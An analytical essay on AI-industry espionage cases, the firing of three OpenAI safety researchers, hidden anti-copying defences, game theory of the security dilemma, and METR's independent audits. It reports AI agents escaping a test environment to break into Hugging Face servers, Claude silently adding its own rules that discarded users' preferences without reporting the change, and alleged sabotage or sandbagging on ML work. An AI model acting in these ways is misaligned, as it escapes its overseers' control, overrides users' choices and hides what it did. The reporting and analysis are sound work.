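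Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the public, who learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

The clearest proven theft was at Google, where an engineer, Linwei Ding, copied more than 1,000 confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, but contained no model weights. Ding pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco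 convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

xAI has gone to the civil courts. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, claiming that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired away xAI's staff to get at its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that second suit but let xAI file a revised complaint. xAI had described what its former employees did, but not enough to show that OpenAI had obtained or used the secrets. Accusers in distillation cases have the same difficulty.

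According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television, and had been there for about two days. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Security cameras had shown him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. A hidden camera also filmed him allegedly checking the device.

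ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors, arguing to keep Alfozan in jail, said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project. They said he had replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. He also had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. These facts might indicate a plan to spy for a foreign government, but they also fit an engineer who was about to take parental leave and planned to work at home afterwards. They are stronger evidence that he might flee than of who the recordings were for.

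Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or theft of trade secrets. A judge first ordered him held because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)), then allowed his release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half himself, and three friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

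The defendant's lawyer filed a motion quoting prosecutors as admitting that they had "found no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026)). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they asked a judge in early December to return him to custody. After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

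### Whether to disclose a breach

OpenAI handled its two breaches differently. In 2023 its executives decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. In 2026 OpenAI called in the FBI, and the case was public two weeks after the recorder was found.

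The main argument for disclosure is that it warns others, as happened after a different kind of breach. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had got into real computer systems, and reported them on 30 July. It later used details that OpenAI had published to build simulations for testing its models. An account of how a spy got a recorder into a meeting room could help other companies in the same way.

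However, the company that gives the warning bears most of the cost. Customers may lose confidence, regulators may ask questions, and other attackers learn about the company's weaknesses. Suppose publicity costs the victim $20 million in lost business and earns it $5 million in goodwill. Suppose also that five rivals each face a 20% chance of the same attack, which would cost each of them $100 million, and that a warning would halve that chance.

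Benefit to the rivals = 5 × (0.20 − 0.10) × $100 million = $50 million

Net cost to the victim = $20 million − $5 million = $15 million

Disclosure is clearly worthwhile for the industry, but a company that considers only its own interests stays quiet. In a close race, it may even prefer that its rivals remain exposed.

There can be good reasons to delay disclosure. If OpenAI had announced the recorder on the day it was found, the culprit could have destroyed evidence or left the country before the FBI had a suspect. That reason no longer applies after an arrest, and it does not explain why OpenAI kept the 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. Silence is also risky. When news of the breach came out, OpenAI had to answer for both the breach and hiding it, and outsiders had more reason to wonder what else they had not been told.

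The American government had its own reasons to publicise the Alfozan case. In the Justice Department's announcement, the director of national intelligence said the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" mattered for national security. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's speed and the public announcement as signs of how much the government and the leading developers have at stake. The publicity warned other companies, but it also led the public to settle on an explanation before any court had tested it.

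### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Before OpenAI found the recorder, it had been investigating an article that The Information published on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace the source. In September, its security staff called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

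The security staff found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI suspected these researchers of passing on details of its model designs. It considered Signal an unapproved channel but told the Journal that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*.

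OpenAI was much less specific in public. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the misconduct.

The researchers deny giving The Information their concerns about Astra. In a four-page letter on 8 October, they wrote that dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports a different explanation from each of them:

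| Researcher | What the researcher says about the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, only verbally, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR |
| Wang | OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, which it had granted for recruiting and which IT had not removed when Wang asked |
| Balesni | OpenAI punished the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests |

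OpenAI had asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something the company wanted to keep secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them. Balesni also worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

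The dispute is hard to settle partly because the same fact can be a trade secret and a safety concern. Rivals would like to know how Astra's design improves performance, but the design also makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, which safety researchers would want to know. Korbak, Wang and Balesni had co-written a 2025 paper in favour of preserving this kind of monitoring. It would be difficult to discuss the danger in any depth without revealing something about the design.

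### Do measures against spies silence safety concerns?

The three researchers' case shows that a search for leaks can catch people who work on safety. Disappearing messages and private contact with outsiders could come from a spy, an employee leaking to a journalist, or a researcher who wants a second opinion. Security staff have no quick way to tell which.

It is harder to show that other employees then keep quiet. The letter is direct testimony, but it comes from people with a grievance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier complained to Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. But he blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff, so his complaint is not evidence about measures against spies.

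Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to its board after the 2023 breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. Woo and Palazzolo first reported, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him rather than warning him because of his security memo. If his account is right, OpenAI used a rule against leaks to punish an employee who wanted stronger protection against spies.

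Some evidence suggests that strict secrecy and outside scrutiny can exist together, at least when the company chooses who examines it and what they examine. In August, the safety group METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident. In a separate three-week trial that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, tested an OpenAI system for monitoring its models and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR did not check this. In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

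An employee who thinks the company has chosen the wrong subject is in a weaker position. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people responsible inside the company. It does not equally protect someone who consults an outside researcher on Signal. Nobody has published figures on how often staff raised concerns before and after the dismissals, and a simple count would miss those too frightened to speak. The dismissals probably deterred some staff from speaking, given what the three lost, but the size of this effect is unknown.

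Vague rules protect secrets partly by making people avoid anything close to what is forbidden, and at an AI developer much of that is safety research. OpenAI could reduce this effect without relaxing its security by telling staff exactly which facts they may discuss, with whom and by what means. It could also explain to dismissed employees in writing what they did wrong.

### Suspicion by nationality

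Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi, and both cases encourage employers to scrutinize foreign staff more closely. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that American companies, including Google and OpenAI, had tightened their vetting over fears of Chinese espionage. Some attention to foreign ties is reasonable, since a government can threaten an employee's relatives or appeal to the employee's patriotism. American export rules can also require a licence before certain foreign citizens may work with controlled technology.

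But nationality is a poor way to find a spy. Imagine a company with 5,000 employees, 500 of them from a country known for espionage. Suppose one of those 500 is a spy, and so is one of the other 4,500. Employees from that country are then nine times as likely to be spies, yet investigating all 500 would put 499 innocent people under suspicion and miss one of the two spies. The strongest evidence against Ding was his uploads, and against Alfozan it is the camera footage, and a company can look for such conduct in all employees, whatever their nationality.

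Broad suspicion also does harm. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, from 2018 to 2022, and ended it after critics said it had treated people with ties to China as suspects. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers there.

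AI developers depend heavily on researchers born in China, who can easily find work elsewhere. In 2025 the physicist Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, and wrote that about 40% of the reason was Anthropic's hostile statements about China, which the company had called an "adversarial nation".

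## Whether hidden defences lead to more hidden defences

A developer that treats its rivals as likely thieves may make them more guarded in turn. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one party takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The classic account, Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), is about states, which have no higher authority to protect them. If one state builds warships to guard its trade, and its neighbour sees that they could also blockade a port and builds its own, both have spent money without becoming safer.

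Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether others can tell defensive steps from hostile ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell defence from attack | The most dangerous case | A dilemma, but all sides may be able to feel secure at once |
| Others can tell them apart | No dilemma, though an aggressor may still attack | The safest case |

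Copiers seem to have the advantage over developers. A million exchanges cost as little as $336,000 in the earlier example. If Anthropic's newest defences cut what copiers collect by 90 to 99%, and copiers can make up the loss by buying more, the same material would cost between $3.4 million and $34 million. That is still far less than the hundreds of millions spent on a leading training run, though a copier gets only some of the original model's skills.

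A hidden defence also fails the second condition. An engineer who gets a visible refusal knows which request the developer blocked and can judge whether the refusal was reasonable. A hidden measure has to look like normal service, so a rival cannot inspect it. If the rival does find it, it learns what that measure did, but not why the developer wanted it or how many others there are. The people who found the marker in Claude Code faced this uncertainty. Developers face the same uncertainty about copiers, since copying can look like ordinary testing.

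The comparison with states has limits. States can see their neighbours' warships, but developers don't react to a hidden defence until they discover or suspect it. Companies can also use courts and contracts, although these are little help to an American developer against a Chinese one.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows when one developer's hidden defences lead another to hide its own. Two developers, A and B, each choose open or hidden defences. All figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

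- A developer with open defences expects to lose L to copying. Hidden defences halve that loss.
- Hiding costs a developer 10, through customers' mistrust and mistakes that nobody reports.
- If both are open, each saves 20 because they warn each other about copiers.
- A developer loses 30 if its rival hides, because its engineers can no longer rely on the rival's product and have to check for interference.

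Take L = 40 first. Each cell gives A's total loss, then B's, so lower numbers are better.

| L = 40 | B open | B hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A open | 20, 20 | 70, 30 |
| A hidden | 30, 70 | 60, 60 |

If B is open, A does better by staying open (20 against 30). If B hides, A does better by hiding too (60 against 70). The game therefore has two equilibria, both open and both hidden, which are pairs of choices that neither developer would want to change alone. Both developers prefer the open one, so they face a coordination problem.

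Now let the expected loss from copying double.

| L = 80 | B open | B hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A open | 60, 60 | 110, 50 |
| A hidden | 50, 110 | 80, 80 |

A does better by hiding whether or not B hides, and the same is true of B. The only equilibrium is for both to hide, and each then loses 80 instead of the 60 it would lose if neither hid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off.

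Hiding saves a developer L/2 − 10, but it gives up the 20 from shared warnings if the rival is open. The result therefore depends on L:

| Expected loss from copying | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Both stay open |
| 20 to 60 | Coordination problem with two equilibria |
| 60 to 120 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 120 | Both hide, and both are better off than if both were open |

Jervis thought cooperation more likely when each side expects the other to cooperate, and in the coordination range this expectation decides the outcome. If A thinks there is a chance q that B is open, A should stay open when

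20q > L/2 − 10

At L = 40, A needs to be more than 50% confident in B, and at L = 50 it needs to be more than 75% confident. A discovery can therefore set off a spiral. If A was 80% confident and then finds a hidden measure in B's product, its confidence might fall to 40%, which is below both thresholds, and A would start hiding measures as well.

In the prisoner's dilemma range, the discovery does not change A's choice, because A would hide even if it fully trusted B. An observer who saw B hide first and A second might think B had provoked A, when both were responding to the same losses.

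Developers can regain some restraint when they deal with each other repeatedly. At L = 80, a developer that starts to hide its defences saves 10 a year until its rival notices and hides its own, then loses an extra 20 a year. Over two years, it comes out ahead only if its secret lasts more than 16 months. Anthropic's marker stayed secret for about three months. In this example, a developer whose secret lasted that long would save 2.5 and then lose 35.

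### The escalation argument

The case that hidden defences breed more of the same rests on five premises:

1. Competition raises the loss from copying.
2. Hiding a defence pays the developer that does it.
3. Rivals or customers discover hidden defences.
4. They regard what they discover as hostile.
5. The other side responds with hidden defences of its own.

The first premise is probably true. Training costs are rising, and the largest campaign that Anthropic reported in September was more than ten times the size of the largest in February. But better open defences would lower the loss again. Anthropic and OpenAI announced most of the strongest measures they took in late 2026, which would move the game back towards coordination.

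The second premise has less support. Anthropic gave up the Claude Code marker and made the Fable 5 safeguard visible, and it said that it had made the wrong trade-off with the safeguard. Hiding evidently had bigger drawbacks than it had expected. However, a hidden defence that worked well would still be secret, so the public record contains mainly the failures. The same bias affects the third premise, because the only known hidden defences are those that have been revealed, and nobody can say what share stay hidden.

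Much of the reaction to the discovery of hidden defences was hostile, as the fourth premise predicts. Lambert, quoted in Fortune (2026), called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". The AI researcher Ethan Caballero wrote that the Fable 5 limits had "induced the angriest reaction from AI researchers" Caballero had ever seen (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). Reactions to the marker were more mixed, and many Claude users outside China thought it reasonable.

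The fifth premise is the argument's most important step, but it is also the weakest. There is no public case of a developer adding a hidden defence because it had discovered a rival's. Alibaba banned Claude Code from its offices, but its staff could see that restriction. China's government publicly warned about the program, and the countermeasures it threatened in September were a reply to Washington. The lack of a known case doesn't disprove the premise, since a well-hidden reply would leave no public trace.

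That step matters because escalation keeps going only if each hidden defence leads to at least one more on average. Suppose that a developer has six rivals, that they have an 80% chance of discovering a hidden defence, that half of them regard it as hostile, and that 10% of those respond with one of their own:

New hidden defences per existing one = 6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.24

At that rate, 100 hidden defences would lead to 24 more, those 24 to about six, and the process would soon die out. It would sustain itself only if at least 42% of the offended rivals responded in kind.

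### The sabotage allegations of November 2026

Hidden defences can also damage trust without leading other developers to copy them. On 24 November 2026, Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath and once contracted for Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" if people used them for machine-learning research. The post had nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse compared two image models trained on the same artwork and presented the one built with Google's Gemini after 4,000 training steps as better than the one built with Claude after 24,000.

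The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model that estimated members' IQ. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test Kozloski published. When a member marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, the system threw out the whole entry, including the preference for blue eyes. Keeper estimated that this had happened to about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks. It was still gathering evidence for the IQ claim.

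Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, had already told Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time", meaning while the model is answering customers. On 27 November he added that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He thought some of the reports showed "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. According to *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the statement, Arbus also called the hidden Fable 5 safeguard a mistake and asked people with complaints to send in their session IDs, which Claude Code can display.

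Overcaution explains the Keeper case fairly well. Keeper does not compete with Anthropic, so this probably wasn't a defence against a rival. In the log that Kozloski published, Claude apparently agreed to a policy on race, later removed it under a rule of its own, and didn't report the change. The rule also deleted eye colour, which looks more like clumsy caution about race than a plan to ruin the product. Either way, the system ignored the choices of Keeper's members without telling them.

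The complaints about machine learning are harder to separate from Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5.2. When it released the model, it announced that it had used training to hold back some skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing efficient code for AI chips and improving the design of language models. In these areas, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. Anthropic said that other machine-learning research was unaffected and that it did not alter these abilities while the model was in use. Anthropic announced this limit and applies it to every customer, so it is not covert, but customers may not know whether it covers their task.

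### Whether ordinary faults now look deliberate

Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that hidden defences lead to more hidden defences. Breunig, who founded the software company Cmpnd, blames the hidden Fable 5 safeguard for the loss of trust among people who work on advanced AI. Developers train their models to make decisions without asking, so a model makes many choices that its user never sees. In Breunig's experiments, Claude changed several variables at once after a passing remark, and Breunig had to find the changes and rerun the tests. GPT and GLM models caused similar problems. Written instructions to change one thing at a time mostly solved them.

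The accusers' evidence was also weak. Breunig had seen screenshots and anecdotes, but no complete records that others could examine or experiments they could repeat. Both Kozloski and Astropulse relied on audits by Gemini, a competitor's model. Schirano reported that Claude would admit its mistakes, but Breunig pointed out that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision.

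*Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the first attempt to measure the problem, a preliminary study on Xinya Du's website. It covered 295 sessions of Claude Code running Opus 5.5. The tasks stayed the same, but the introduction varied. Some sessions had no introduction. In others, it described the code as training material for a new language model, and in some of these it also said that no human would check the result.

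| Test | No introduction compared with the full one |
|---|---|
| Speeding up code for AI chips, 8 model designs | Success fell from 92% to 69% |
| The same task, 36 model designs | Success about 7% lower, with a plausible range from 25% lower to 11% higher |
| Finding a planted error in a training program, 81 sessions | Claude always found it, but took 19% more steps |

The drop was large in the first test but smaller in the bigger one, where the result is consistent with no difference. Claude also worked more when it believed it was helping to build another model, which is the opposite of holding back. In the first test, 39% of the sessions where it believed this ran out of time, compared with 5% of the others, so some apparent failures may have been unfinished work. The study did not include Fable 5.2, the model with the announced limits, so it cannot settle the complaints about that model.

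Ordinary faults are common enough to produce many stories of suspected hidden defences. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 63% of research tests, Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment. A customer who saw that happen could easily suspect a hidden limit.

It is reasonable for known secrecy to increase this suspicion. Suppose that a strange fault appears in 10% of normal sessions and in 50% of sessions where a developer is secretly interfering. A fault then multiplies the odds of interference by five. A customer who starts with a 0.1% suspicion ends with about 0.5%. After the Fable 5 case, the same customer might start at 5%:

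Odds after the fault = (5/95) × (0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.26, a probability of about 21%

The fault is the same in both cases, but the second customer seriously suspects interference, even though an innocent fault is still nearly four times as likely. Anthropic's denial may not change that customer's mind much, because a company that was secretly interfering would probably deny it too.

People shared screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card along with the new complaints, which is direct evidence that the June case contributed to the November one. But suspicion of Anthropic predates June. *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (LLMBase, 2026) reports that in March the company was already denying in court that it could secretly manipulate copies of Claude that the Pentagon was using. A better test, which nobody has published, would show users the same faults under different companies'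 names and ask which ones they thought were deliberate.

Critics and Anthropic also disagree about what counts as sabotage. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, replied to Arbus that a company commits sabotage if it silently makes a model worse at tasks that compete with its own business. He thought open refusals were different, though still not good. Sweeney's definition covers the June safeguard but not a fault that Anthropic neither intended nor knew about.

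The accusers responded by turning away from Anthropic's models. Schirano wrote a tool that sends work meant for Claude to OpenAI's or Google's models instead, and Astropulse promised to stop using Anthropic's models until there was proof that the matter was resolved. In the game, open defences become more attractive when hiding them drives customers away.

### Sequence and cause

Alibaba's ban, which came within days of the marker's exposure, is the response most likely to have been caused by a hidden defence. But some other Chinese companies did not ban the program, so the discovery alone was not enough to cause a ban. Unlike most of them, Alibaba had a competing product to promote, Qoder, and Anthropic had recently accused it of copying. Qoder holds 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI programming tools, according to a report by the research company IDC that ChinAI cites. A popular commenter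 on Zhihu wrote that Chinese companies' own programmers had rarely used such tools, and expected bans to give the tools the users and feedback they needed to improve.

Politics could also explain the hostility. American chip controls and accusations of theft had strained relations before anyone found the marker, and China's government might have warned against an American programming tool on a weaker pretext. Showing that the marker caused the warning would require evidence of how the government treated similar American products without one.

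Nearly all the evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic, which built the decoys, the marker and the hidden safeguard. The evidence may therefore reflect Anthropic's habits more than the pressures on developers in general. If those pressures were decisive, Anthropic's competitors, which face the same copiers, would probably have hidden defences too. They may have kept such defences secret, or they may have found that open measures work well enough.

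At least twice, exposure led Anthropic to retreat rather than escalate. The retreat from the marker may have been less complete than it seemed, because the engineer who explained it said the team already had stronger measures. If those were also hidden, Anthropic had replaced one covert defence with another that was harder to find.

The copying also began before the hidden defences. American agencies date it to late 2024, more than a year before the Claude Code marker, and the copiers were already hiding behind false accounts. In a security dilemma, each side would leave the other alone if it could be sure of the other's intentions. If a Chinese developer is determined to copy Claude, Anthropic cannot stop it by being more open, and the developer will keep looking for ways round any defence, hidden or not. The dilemma better describes relations between developers that mainly want to protect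 themselves, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Anthropic and a Chinese company that only wants a good programming tool. These are also the companies that hidden measures are most likely to turn into opponents by mistake.

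## How rivals could check one another without exposing their secrets

A developer that could look inside a rival would not have to guess at its intentions. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that enough inspection lets states escape the security dilemma, because neither side has to trust the other if it would quickly detect cheating. The paper concludes that states still make so few arms control agreements because inspectors learn too much. Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Similarly, someone who searches a developer's training data for answers generated by a rival's model will see how the developer chooses and cleans its data, which is one of its most valuable secrets.

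### Two limits on access

Coe and Vaynman set two requirements for a workable agreement. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating a bad bet (transparency), but not so much that the inspected side would be safer without the agreement (security). In a simplified form, with a standing for the level of access:

Transparency: d(a) × L ≥ G

Security: h(a) ≤ V

Here d(a) is the chance that inspectors catch a cheater, L is what the cheater then loses, and G is what the cheater gains by cheating. The harm from exposed secrets is h(a), and V is what the agreement is worth to the inspected company. Both d and h rise with access, so the first requirement sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

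Suppose two developers agree not to distil each other's models. The agreement is worth $50 million a year to each. Cheating would gain a developer $80 million, and getting caught would cost it $100 million. All figures in this example are invented.

| Level of access | Chance of catching a cheater | Harm if a neutral auditor inspects | Harm if the rival inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written assurances | 5% | none | none |
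| 2. Totals of chip use | 15% | $1 million | $10 million |
| 3. A list of data sources | 50% | $5 million | $60 million |
| 4. The data, and reruns of parts of the training | 85% | $30 million | $250 million |
| 5. All code, documents and staff | 95% | $120 million | $600 million |

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 80%, which requires inspection at level 4 or higher. If a neutral auditor inspects, the company can tolerate level 4 but not level 5, so only level 4 meets both requirements. If the rival's own staff inspect, the company can tolerate only level 2, at which they would miss 85% of cheaters. In that case, the developers cannot reach an agreement, even if both want one and neither plans to cheat.

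Coe and Vaynman find the same obstacle in three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would reveal its military weaknesses, while France refused to rely on limits without them. The great powers did limit battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

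Distillation is much harder to observe than the construction of a battleship, because the data it uses can fit on a phone. At four bytes per token, a million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 gigabytes.

### Tests on each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a form of inspection that needs very little access. In the summer of 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models through the API, with some of the usual filters relaxed, and in August they published the results together. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Both companies put the models in simulated situations to look for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery of users and willingness to help with abuse.

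Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with abuse more often, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. However, ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) lists o4-mini among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules). Both findings can be true, since a model may resist jailbreaks and still agree to a plain harmful request, and they show why a second company's tests are useful.

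OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models because each already sold the other's testers most of the access they needed. The tests therefore showed how the models behaved but not how the companies had trained them. The exercise did not end the rivalry, and in the same month Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider access to Claude.

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies were close to agreeing on another round of tests of each other's models. Defences against copying have made such tests more awkward, because classifiers may flag a rival's testers as copiers. The testers also end up with useful training material. A copier might want a million exchanges, and a tester that keeps 100,000 transcripts already has a tenth of that. The company that supplied the transcripts has only a promise that nobody will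 train on them.

### An auditor inside Anthropic

A neutral auditor can see more than a rival could. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outside evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. It wants these evaluators to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR, an independent evaluator, worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

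Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's largest assessment so far, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks from 12 August, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

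METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The public part of the evidence is a combined score across many benchmarks, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

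Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is believable, because a rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome would know where to direct its own research. But the redactions could also hide evidence that Anthropic found embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

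As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but he thinks readers should not have to rely on trust and urges Congress to subpoena the full report. A subpoena would put the evidence before elected officials, but it would also give more people access to secrets that Anthropic's rivals want.

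The auditor's access did uncover something outsiders could not have found. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and keeps fuller private versions. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was narrowly correct, but a reader would have assumed a comfortable margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

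Several things limit METR's independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also has a reason to soften its criticism because it depends on companies to invite it, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it access in future.

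Redaction mattered much less in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The answer is less useful to a competitor than an account of how one company speeds up its research, so the severity of the trade-off can depend on the subject, even for the same auditor.

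An auditor trusted by four rivals is also a good target for spies. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and in May others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that the attackers apparently got no sensitive information, but it treats both incidents as near misses. In the example above, the harm from a neutral auditor at level 4 was $30 million. If there were also a 10% chance that a thief would pass everything to the rival, at a cost of $250 million, the expected harm would rise to $55 million and the agreement would no longer be worthwhile.

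### Failure or interference

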